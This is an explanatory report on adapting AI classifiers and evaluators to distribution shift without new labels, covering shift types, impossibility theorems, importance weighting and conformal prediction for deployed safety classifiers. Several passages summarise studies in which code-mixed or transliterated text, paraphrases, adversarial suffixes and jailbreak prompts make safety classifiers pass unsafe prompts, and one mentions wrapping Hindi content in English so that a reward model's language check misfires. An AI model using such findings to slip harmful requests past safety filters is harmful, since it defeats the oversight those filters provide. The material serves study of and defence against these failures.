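# Adapting AI classifiers and evaluators to new conditions without new labels

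## Source data, target data and the kinds of shift between them

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples and tends to do best on inputs that resemble them. Unsupervised domain adaptation applies when the inputs have changed and nobody has labelled the new ones. It uses the old labelled data and the new inputs to try to recover some of the lost accuracy.

In a typical case from content moderation, a platform trains a hate-speech detector and sets its decision thresholds on English posts, then starts to receive many unlabeled posts that mix English with Tamil. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) built a controlled version of this case in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a small language model pretrained on many languages, to score English posts for hate. Posts scoring below 0.031 passed, those above 0.80 were flagged,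 and the rest went to human review. They then ran 3,017 test posts through the system twice, once in English and once in a machine-made Tamil-English version with the same meaning.

Rewriting the English posts in Tamil-English changed the decision for 26.5% of them. The share of all posts sent for review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. The share of hateful posts missed fell from 4.0% to 1.1%. The researchers could count these errors only because each rewritten post kept the label of its English original, and a platform has no such labels for live traffic. They also discarded about a quarter of the generated posts as faulty, so the figures are from a stress test, not from natural Tamil-English writing.

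The effect of a shift in input text varies with the kind of shift and with the classifier. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models to label the safety of the same Bangla prompts in three written forms. The models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script, 49.1% when the prompts mixed in words from another language, and 63.4% in Latin letters. Changing the alphabet therefore caused many more errors than mixing languages. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) compared safety classifiers whose safety training was only in English, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. On mixed-language prompts, the score fell from 86.69 to 45.59 for Aegis-2.0 but only from 95.35 to 92.95 for GuardReasoner.

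Knowing that the inputs have changed does not tell an operator which errors will increase. For example, a system may not perform best in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that 22 of 61 model configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English, although they tested the models' own refusals rather than a separate classifier.

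### Classifiers, evaluators and features

*Source data* here means the labelled data on which a model was trained, English posts in the opening case. *Target data* means the inputs from the new conditions, without labels unless stated otherwise. A *classifier* assigns an input to a class. An *evaluator* is a model that scores or judges outputs, and four types matter for what follows:

- A *reward model* gives a response a number, usually after training on pairs of responses of which one was preferred. Developers use the number to train language models.
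- A *language-model judge* is a general language model with a prompt that asks for a rating, say from 1 to 5.
- A *safety classifier*, also called a guard model or guardrail, labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless.
- A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text.

The same evaluator can be applied to many targets. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes reward models trained on one general chat dataset and tested on paraphrased responses, on French and Spanish translations, and on mathematics and code. The chat dataset is the source, and each test set is a different target.

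*Features* are the quantities a classifier uses to describe an input. An *embedding* is a list of features computed by a neural network, and similar inputs usually have embeddings that are close together. Many adaptation methods use only the embeddings, not the raw text, sound or image.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write *x* for an input and *y* for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that input with that label, and it factors in two ways:

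p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The first form starts with an input and gives the probability of each label for it. The second starts with a class and draws an input from it. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts in the usual way, by which factor differs between source and target.

**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, where contrast and brightness change but a pedestrian's label does not. Translation comes close to covariate shift too. In *PolyGuard* (2025), Kumar, Jain and colleagues had people label English texts and their translations into 16 languages as harmful or safe. The majority labels for the originals and translations agreed almost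 perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (1 is full agreement, 0 is chance), but individual annotators agreed far less, at 0.46. Disagreement between annotators is a good reason to treat *y* as a draw from p(y|x) rather than a fixed function of *x*, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) does.

**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose half of the source prompts are harmful, and a certain phrase occurs in 8% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. A prompt with the phrase is then harmful with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 80%. If only 10% of the target prompts are harmful and nothing else changes, the probability falls to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.018), or about 31%. So p(y|x) has changed even though p(x|y) has not. If each input could belong to only one class, p(y|x) would have stayed the same, and the shift would also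 count as covariate shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between the two kinds of shift subtle.

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the right label for a given input changes. In the strict definition, p(x) stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* gives the example of sorting newspaper articles into local and world news, where the same article changes class with the location of the newspaper. A safety classifier faces concept shift when a company rewrites its content policy. The prompts look the same as before, so the inputs alone may not reveal the change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which p(x) can also change and new classes can appear, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Here the term excludes new classes,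 which are a separate problem.

Real shifts rarely involve only one kind of change. Kumar and colleagues compared the harms in a mostly synthetic English dataset with those in real multilingual conversations. The most common categories were non-violent crimes and hate in the first, and sex crimes and sexual content in the second. For a classifier moved from the first dataset to the second, both the languages and the contents of the "harmful" class change. Correcting the overall share of harmful prompts would not fix this, because p(x|y) has changed too. Intent complicates this further, since mixed-language prompts may come from people who write that way every day or from someone trying to get past the filter.

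The choice of features can also turn one kind of shift into another. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an early version of a multilingual safety classifier was trained on translations of harmful prompts only, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The correct label for that sentence had not changed, but text in a non-Latin script was harmful in the source data and is mostly harmless in the target data. If a classifier relies on the script, covariate shift in the text becomes concept shift in that feature. An embedding that discards the wrong information can have the same effect, which is then harder to notice.

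### Which data is available

Methods also differ in what they need at the moment of adaptation.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled, at hand | Unlabelled | Before use |
| Source-free adaptation | Gone; only the trained model remains | Unlabelled, the whole set | Before use |
| Test-time adaptation | Usually gone | Unlabelled, arriving as a stream | During use |
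| Domain generalisation | Labelled, often from several domains | None | Before any target input arrives |
| Fine-tuning on target labels | Optional | Labelled | Before use |

The platform in the opening case has both its English training posts and a stock of mixed-language posts, so it can compare them directly. A company that downloads a safety classifier often has the weights but not the training data. It can still collect a month of its own traffic and adapt the model to that before switching it on. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) defines this as the source-free setting. If the company cannot wait, it has to update the model on each batch as it arrives. Inputs that arrive close together are often related, however. An hour of traffic may come almost entirely from one region, and a model that adapts to that hour may be wrong for the next.

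Terminology varies between papers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses "test-time adaptation" as an umbrella term that includes adaptation to a whole target set. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) distinguishes *fully* test-time adaptation, which does not change the original training, from methods that add a training task in advance so that the model can adapt later. In this report, test-time adaptation means updating a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it is given to classify.

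The last two rows of the table, domain generalisation and fine-tuning on target labels, fall outside this report's definition of adaptation. Domain generalisation tries to make a model robust in advance, without using target data. Fine-tuning on target labels requires paying for annotation, but it can work very well where the labels exist. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on 7,172 labelled Bangla items, each in all three written forms, and it misclassified at most 1.0% of unsafe test prompts as safe in any form. That result probably makes the classifier look better than it is, because most of the safe prompts in both the training and test data were product reviews that the researchers had turned into customer-support requests with fixed templates, and a classifier can learn to recognise the templates.

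### Two measures of error: EER and AUROC

Studies of adaptation often report one of two numbers, and a small example can define both. Suppose an evaluator scores four harmful prompts 9, 8, 6 and 4, and four harmless prompts 7, 3, 2 and 1. The system blocks every prompt that scores above 5.

At this threshold, one harmful prompt in four (the 4) gets through, so the false acceptance rate is 25%. One harmless prompt in four (the 7) is blocked, so the false rejection rate is also 25%. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal, so here it is 25%. A lower EER is better.

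The *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example, here a harmful prompt, scores higher than a random negative one. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The scores of 9 and 8 are each higher than all four harmless scores, and the 6 and 4 are each higher than three, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. A perfect ranking gives 1, and chance gives 0.5.

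If the target conditions add 3 points to every score, the ranking stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.875 and the EER is still 25%, at a new threshold of 8. But at the old threshold of 5, the system catches every harmful prompt and blocks half of the harmless ones. The Tamil-English result looks roughly like this, with less missed hate and more wrong flags.

Evaluators show the effect on a larger scale. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) scored the same responses in 23 languages and measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better of two responses to one prompt gets the higher score. This is close to AUROC, though AUROC also compares responses to different prompts. On safety data, one reward model's pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but the same threshold accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian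 ones.

Setting a separate threshold for each language, so that the same share of responses passes in each, would remove much of that gap without labels. This assumes that good responses are equally common in every language, meaning there is no label shift. It also requires identifying the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard language-identification tool misidentified 44% of the prompts as English, and acceptance rose from the intended 50% to 75%.

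Neither measure depends on class proportions, so pure label shift does not change them. Users may still notice the shift, because it changes the share of flags that are correct. If both error rates are 25% and harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, three flags in four are correct. If only one prompt in ten is harmful, 1,000 prompts produce 75 correct flags and 225 wrong ones, so only one flag in four is correct.

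### The families of method

Four families of methods are meant to correct for such shifts using unlabelled target data. Reweighting gives some source examples more weight than others, so that the labelled data resembles the target in its inputs or class proportions. Clustering groups the target inputs, treats the groups as provisional classes, and interpolates between their statistics and those of the labelled source data. Feature matching transforms the features so that source and target have the same means and covariances. Self-training updates the model on its own predictions for the target inputs, often by treating them as if they were true labels (*pseudo-labels*).

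## What unlabelled data can and cannot determine

Even an unlimited supply of labelled source data and unlabelled target data would leave the target labels open. The argument has five steps:

1. With unlimited data, a learner knows the source distribution p(x, y) and the target distribution of inputs p(x), and nothing else.
2. The target error of a classifier depends on the target's p(x) and also on its p(y|x).
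3. Any p(y|x) can go with any p(x), so two targets can have identical inputs and different labels.
4. A learner that receives identical data from two targets produces the same classifier for both.
5. Wherever the labels of the two targets differ, that classifier is wrong on at least one of them.

The argument can fail only at step 3. If an assumption rules out some combinations of p(x) and p(y|x), the inputs carry information about the labels. One such assumption is label shift, which says that only the class proportions have changed. In the previous section's example, a phrase occurred in 8% of harmful source prompts and 2% of harmless ones. Suppose it occurs in 2.6% of target prompts. Under label shift, the harmful share must be 10%, because 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%. Without that assumption, the phrase could also have become rarer because people with harmful requests use it less often.

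The calculation would also fail if the phrase were equally common in both classes. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) requires more generally that no class's input distribution be a weighted combination of the others', and it also assumes a model of the shift. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) instead assumes that the distributions linking features and labels differ between domains in only a few parameters. Both papers treat the target's p(y|x) as identifiable from the data only under such assumptions.

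### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a safety classifier uses two yes-or-no features of each prompt. Feature 1 is whether the prompt asks for something dangerous, and feature 2 is whether it is in a non-Latin script. In the source data, both features always match the label, where 1 means harmful. In the target data, the two features disagree with each other half the time.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Share of source | Share of target | Label if label = feature 1 | Label if label = feature 2 |
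|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 25% | 0 | 1 |

The rules "label = feature 1" and "label = feature 2" both fit every source label, and no mix of target inputs can rule out either. They give opposite labels to half of the target inputs. On each of those inputs, a classifier is wrong under exactly one of the rules, so its error rates under the two rules add up to at least 50%. Its error rate on the target must therefore be at least 25% under at least one of them.

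A classifier that follows feature 1 has an error rate of either 0% or 50%, depending on which rule is correct. One that flags a prompt only when both features are 1 has an error rate of exactly 25% under either rule. But "harmful if both features are 1" and "harmful if either is 1" also fit the source data. If the learner cannot exclude them, no fixed labels for the two new kinds of input guarantee an error rate below 50%, because one of the four rules always reverses both labels.

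A human reader would immediately pick feature 1 because they know what "harmful" means, not because of anything in the data. The multilingual classifier in the previous section that flagged Chinese small talk had in effect relied on the writing system instead.

Covariate shift holds under both rules, since each rule gives an input the same label in the source and in the target, so assuming it doesn't help to choose between them. The assumption would help if the source and target inputs overlapped. For example, if the features disagreed in 1% of 10,000 labelled source prompts, the labels on those prompts, about 100 in all, would show which rule was right, and covariate shift would justify applying that rule to the target.

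A distribution's *support* is, roughly, the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that if some target inputs lie outside the source's support, two targets can match on everything observed in the source and still differ on those inputs. Guarantees based on covariate shift therefore tend to also require the supports to overlap. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, assume that the source's support contains the target's and state that their guarantees do not cover concept shift.

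The target inputs rule out label shift in this example, because under label shift each class would still produce only features that agree. They also show exactly which inputs the source labels leave undecided.

### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard account of how much worse a classifier can do on the target. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from, for example all linear classifiers on some fixed features. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, every classifier h in H satisfies

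target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × HΔH-divergence + λ

- The *source error* is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong. Labelled source data that h did not train on gives a direct estimate.
- The *HΔH-divergence* compares the two sets of inputs. Take two classifiers in H and find how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs in H. Estimating it takes no labels.
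- λ (lambda) is the error of the best joint classifier, meaning the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. Measuring it takes target labels.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there. The source and target error rates of h* add up to λ, so the target error of h is at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ.

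In the two-rules example, let H contain the two rules and let h be the rule that follows feature 1. The source error of h is 0. The two rules agree on all the source data but disagree on half the target data, so half the divergence is 0.5. The correct rule, whichever it is, belongs to H and makes no errors, so λ is 0. The bound on the target error of h is therefore 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which equals its actual target error if feature 2 determines the label.

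Suppose instead that the correct target label is the opposite of feature 1. Everything the learner can measure, including the source error and the divergence, stays the same because none of it depends on target labels. But λ rises to 0.5 and the bound to 1, and h is wrong on every target input.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge that λ cannot be estimated in practice, because anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it would not need to adapt a source classifier. When they tested their theory on classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible. They based this assumption on knowledge of language, reasoning that a classifier that gives positive words positive weight should work for any product.

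The divergence is also hard to measure in practice. Computing it exactly is intractable for linear classifiers, so Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish source reviews from target reviews and converted its error into a distance. This underestimates the divergence, but a valid bound needs an overestimate. When clothing reviews were the target, more distant source categories produced higher target error, so the distance was useful for ranking sources. It was useless as a numerical guarantee for books and DVDs, where the distance term alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

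### The impossibility theorems

This bound covers even a learner that trains on the source and ignores the target inputs, so a small divergence and a small λ together suffice for even the simplest learner. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift cannot replace either assumption, even for a cleverer method. If either is dropped, then for any learner and any amount of data, some labelling satisfies covariate shift and the other assumption but still gives the learner a target error of at least 50%, with probability at least one half.

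A change to the two-rules example shows why covariate shift and a small λ are not enough. If the target contains only inputs on which the two features disagree, λ is still 0 and covariate shift still holds under both rules, but the rules now assign opposite labels to every target input. Any classifier's error rates under the two rules therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Which one it is may depend on the random sample, but one of the rules must give an error rate of 50% or more for at least half of all samples.

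For covariate shift with a small divergence, the proof uses closely spaced points on a line. The source contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points. Each classifier in H is a threshold, so any two classifiers disagree on a single stretch of the line. Every stretch contains nearly equal shares of the odd points and the even points, so the divergence is tiny. Yet the even points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and covariate shift would hold either way because no point is in both sets.

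Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that giving the missing points a very small source probability would change nothing important in these constructions, which look artificial because the source and target never overlap. In the two-rules example, suppose the features disagree in one source prompt in 100,000. The supports then overlap, but a sample of 10,000 source prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of that data can be unlabelled target inputs, so unlabelled data can provably help when the assumptions are right.

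The impossibility paper also gives two cases in which the learner receives the same data but the same remedy has opposite effects. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. The learner must choose a single threshold, assigning label 1 below it and label 0 above it. Trained on the whole source, it chooses 0.7 and gives every target input label 0. If it gives weight only to source inputs that resemble the target, it moves the threshold to 1 and gives every target input label 1. This reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to 0% if the target labels match the source, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they have flipped. The flipped case violates the covariate shift assumption, but the learner cannot detect this from the target inputs.

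### Why matching features is not enough

The bound suggests finding features that look the same in source and target while keeping the source error low. Domain-adversarial training, for example, adjusts the features until a second classifier can no longer tell the domains apart. This strategy makes both measurable terms of the bound small, but *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which it gets every target label wrong.

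In one example, the source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −½, and the target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 1½. A classifier that assigns label 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either domain. Shifting the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 spreads both evenly from 0 to 1, so the two input distributions match perfectly. But label 1 is now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any classifier on the new feature is right on one domain exactly where it is wrong on the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. The shift has therefore raised λ, the lowest combined error any single classifier can achieve on the two domains, from 0 to 1, and this increase can't be detected without target labels.

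Zhao and colleagues also proved a version of the bound that replaces λ with the rate at which the source's and target's labelling rules disagree, measured on source or target inputs, whichever gives the smaller number. Under covariate shift this term is zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* argues that the term has no definite value when target inputs fall outside the source's support, because the source determines its rule only where it has inputs. In the counterexample, before the inputs move, the term is ½ if the source rule "label 1 above −½" continues unchanged up to 2, but 0 if the source is given another rule that fits it equally well and matches the target labels from 1 to 2.

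When class proportions differ between the source and target domains, a classifier that uses features with the same distribution in both must make errors in at least one of them. Suppose half of the source prompts and 10% of the target prompts are harmful. The classifier flags the same share of prompts in each domain, because the features have the same distribution. It mislabels at least 40% of target prompts if that share is 50%, and at least 40% of source prompts if it is 10%. For any share, the two error rates add up to at least 40%.

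The lower bound in Zhao and colleagues extends this to features that match imperfectly:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D(labels) − D(features))²

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ by at least as much as the features. With the proportions above, D(labels) is about 0.38, so perfectly matched features give a minimum of about 7%, far below the 40% from the direct argument. In the counterexample on the line, the class proportions are equal, so the bound is 0, although the errors add up to 100%. The formula proves that some error is unavoidable when features match perfectly but class proportions differ, but it can badly underestimate the error.

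Zhao and colleagues then trained domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digit images with different digit frequencies. In four source-target pairs, target accuracy rose within ten iterations and then gradually fell while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theorem, though the collections also differ in many ways besides digit frequency. An operator without target labels would have seen only the rising source accuracy, unless they had detected the decline by estimating target accuracy without labels.

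*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls matching features while minimising source error fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that matching features perfectly is too strict a goal when the domains partly overlap, and gives examples in which training on the source data alone works better.

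### The cluster assumption

Many methods that learn from target inputs rely on the *cluster assumption* that inputs form dense groups and the boundary between classes runs through the sparse regions between them. Inputs in the same group then mostly share a label, which links p(x) directly to p(y|x). Weill and Wang note that most theoretical work on pseudo-labels has concerned classification under cluster assumptions or related conditions.

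Suppose an evaluator gives each prompt one score. In the source, harmless prompts score around 2 and harmful ones around 6, and the threshold is 4. In the target, scores form two groups, around 5 and around 9, with almost none near 7. If the new conditions added 3 points to every score, as in the earlier EER example, the assumption holds, and moving the threshold to 7 restores the original accuracy. Even then, the unlabelled scores don't show which group is harmful, so the learner also has to assume that it is still the higher-scoring one.

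The assumption fails if the groups are two languages, each with harmful and harmless prompts in equal numbers. A threshold of 7 then separates the languages and gets half the prompts wrong. The scores could have exactly the same distribution whether the assumption holds or fails, so a clean gap between groups is not evidence that the gap separates the classes. Similarly, reviews of books and kitchenware use very different words, so clustering a mixture of them by vocabulary may well group them by product type instead of by the reviewer's opinion.

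The assumption does not help in the two-rules example. The four kinds of target input are equally common, so no boundary between them is sparser than another.

### Plausible assumptions instead of guarantees

The impossibility results concern the worst case, and an operator may have good reasons to think that the worst case is unlikely. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues write that adaptation clearly works in practice. They see the challenge as finding assumptions that are precise enough to support a guarantee and that an expert on the task could judge. For example, a person can easily assess whether positive words stay positive across products, but can't easily assess whether the HΔH-divergence is small.

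*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) analyses the average case instead of the worst case. It assumes covariate shift and starts from a probability distribution over possible situations, each consisting of a source distribution, a target distribution and a correct labelling rule. The best learner updates these probabilities using the data, then gives each target input its most probable label. The paper measures difficulty by *posterior target label uncertainty*, the average uncertainty (entropy) about the target labels that remains after the update, and proves that this quantity sets a lower limit on any learner's error.

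If the two rules in the earlier example are equally probable, the expected error cannot fall below 25%, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits per target input. If experience with similar filters makes "label = feature 1" 95% probable, following that rule gives an expected error of 5% × 50% = 2.5%, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.14 bits. The worst case is still an error of 50%, but its probability is now only 5%.

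In this framework, target inputs can be evidence about labels. Suppose that in past deployments, whenever danger and script diverged, danger nearly always determined the label. Seeing them diverge again makes the feature-1 rule more probable. But this inference depends entirely on the starting probabilities, which Dong and colleagues treat as known. If those probabilities come from ordinary deployments, they may be badly wrong for a target that someone has arranged to mislead the classifier.

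A learner can also decline to answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a recent approach, testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner must either produce a classifier with low target error or reject the target data. In the two-rules example, the learner would have grounds to reject the data without any labels, because half of the target inputs combine features in ways that never occur in the source. If those two rules are the only candidates, one reliable label for such an input would be enough to choose between them.

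## Reweighting for changed inputs or changed class proportions

Under covariate shift, if the source data cover the target inputs, their labels still apply, but the inputs occur in different proportions in the target. Suppose a developer tests a safety classifier on 1,000 labelled source prompts, 900 in English and 100 that mix languages. The classifier is wrong on 5% of the English prompts and 20% of the mixed ones, so its source error is 6.5%. In the target data, 40% of prompts are in English and 60% are mixed. If the error rate within each group stays the same, the target error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%.

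*Importance weighting* reaches the same figure by counting each source example w(x) times, where

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Each English prompt gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, and each mixed prompt gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. The 45 errors on English prompts then count as 20, and the 20 errors on mixed prompts count as 120. The total is 140 errors per 1,000 prompts, or 14%.

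To derive this in general, let e(x) be the classifier's error rate on input x. Covariate shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so e(x) is the same in source and target. Multiplying and dividing by p_source(x) gives

target error = Σ p_target(x) e(x) = Σ p_source(x) w(x) e(x)

The last sum is an average over source inputs, which have labels. The division requires p_source(x) to be above zero for every input x that can occur in the target. A learner can also minimise the weighted error during training. Shimodaira proposed this in 2000, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) recount in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

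### Estimating the weights

With two kinds of prompt, a developer can find the weights by counting. Embeddings rarely repeat exactly, so the usual method there is to train a second classifier that predicts whether an input came from the source or the target. This takes no target labels. Pool n_s source inputs and n_t target inputs, and let d(x) be the probability that an input x from the pool is a target input. By Bayes' rule, d(x) / (1 − d(x)) equals n_t p_target(x) / (n_s p_source(x)), so

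w(x) = (n_s / n_t) × d(x) / (1 − d(x))

If the developer pools the 1,000 source prompts with 500 target prompts, the pool contains 100 mixed prompts from the source and 300 from the target. For a mixed prompt, d(x) is 0.75, the odds are 3, and the weight is 2 × 3 = 6, as before.

The method needs accurate probabilities from the second classifier, but a classifier can tell the domains apart well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Lipton and colleagues warn that logistic regression, the usual choice for the second classifier, is not guaranteed to produce correct weights.

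Even correct weights make the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate it. The *effective sample size* (ESS) is a rough measure of the loss:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the 1,000 weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 3,778, so the ESS is about 265. The weighted error is roughly as noisy as one measured on 265 equally weighted prompts. If the shift is mild, the unweighted estimate may be the better choice, since its bias can be smaller than the noise that weighting adds.

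### When weighting is unnecessary

Suppose the probability that a prompt is harmful is a logistic function of some features, and the classifier is a logistic regression on the same features. The same parameters are then correct for every input, whether it is common in the source or in the target. With enough source data, an unweighted fit estimates these parameters accurately, and weighting only makes the estimates noisier.

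*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems in which the model family contains the true rule, maximum likelihood on the source data alone has a worst-case target error within a constant factor of the best any algorithm can achieve. That error is roughly proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n, where n is the number of source examples and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much source and target inputs reveal about the parameters. The error is therefore large when target predictions depend on parameters that the source data barely constrain. Weighting the source examples would not help, because it adds no information about those parameters.

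Weighting does help when no model in the family fits all inputs. In the previous section's example with labels 1, 0 and 1 along a line, no threshold was right for all inputs, and the best one depended on which inputs counted most. For such cases, the same paper gives an error bound for weighted maximum likelihood that holds if no weight is too large.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, caution that retraining large neural networks on reweighted examples may be problematic. One likely reason is that a network able to fit every training label has almost no training error left to reweight.

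Weill and Wang study flexible models with a penalty on complexity, and argue that these need adaptation even if the model family contains the true rule. Developers normally choose the penalty's strength by testing on source data, but the best strength for the target can be different. In one experiment, Weill and Wang classified 900 raisins into two varieties. They assigned each raisin to the source or target at random, with a probability that depended on one measured feature, which guaranteed covariate shift. The best penalty for the target was about 100 times the best one for the source.

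They compared methods by log-loss, which is high for confident wrong probabilities, so lower is better. Choosing the penalty on source data gave an average loss of 0.502 over 100 runs. Two importance-weighting methods gave 0.478 and 0.469, while choosing with the true target labels gave 0.373. Weighting therefore achieved at most about a quarter of the improvement possible with target labels, and the 95% confidence intervals for both weighting methods overlapped with that of the source-only method. Their own method, which uses pseudo-labels, reached 0.428.

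### Collapsed weights in four safety classifiers

The preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applies importance weighting to *conformal prediction*, which gives each input a set of possible labels. The sets are constructed to contain the true label with a chosen probability, here 90%. *Coverage* is the share of inputs whose set contains the true label.

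A labelled calibration sample determines which labels go in each set. Each calibration example gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The cut-off is the value that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. If the cut-off is 0.3, a new prompt's set includes every label whose probability is at least 0.7. If the classifier gives a prompt an 80% probability of being harmful, the set contains only "harmful". If it gives 50%, the set is empty. With a cut-off of 0.6, the 50% prompt would get both labels. Leong's system makes a decision only when the set contains exactly one label, and abstains otherwise.

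Coverage is at least 90% on average if new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration sample, but it can be much lower after a shift. Weighting each calibration example by w(x) before finding the cut-off restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are accurate. Leong attributes this result to Tibshirani and co-authors (2019).

Leong tested fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which have 86 million parameters each, and two much larger classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each classifier had 300 calibration prompts. The three shifts were to paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier, and jailbreak prompts from public collections. Leong calls the last shift "temporal", although the prompts are not in chronological order. After a separate detector raised an alarm, a logistic regression on the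 classifier's embeddings estimated the weights, which the system limited to between 0.1 and 10.

For every classifier except DeBERTa, all 300 weights fell to the lower limit of 0.1 under all three shifts. This happened because the logistic regression separated source from target embeddings perfectly and gave every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being a target prompt. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the system was no longer adapting to the target, and nothing in its output showed this.

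The ESS in these cases was 300 out of 300. A high ESS means only that the weights are nearly equal, which is reassuring when source and target are nearly the same but a warning sign when another test has found a large shift.

DeBERTa's weights did vary. Under paraphrasing, the effective sample size was 46 and weighting raised coverage from 0.395 to 0.785. Under the adversarial suffixes, which attackers had optimised against DeBERTa, 92.7% of the weights were at the lower limit and weighting raised coverage by only 0.02.

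One cause of the collapse is the number of dimensions. Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and ShieldGemma's have 3,584, far more than the number of prompts. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can usually separate any two groups of points, even groups formed at random. Leong checked this on Text-Moderation, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, by splitting 500 prompts from one distribution into a false source and target. The logistic regression was right on 94% of the prompts it trained on, but its AUROC on new prompts was 0.53, close to chance. In this test only 30% of the weights fell to the limit, compared with nearly all under a real shift, so the real difference between the domains contributed too. Leong did not run this control on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

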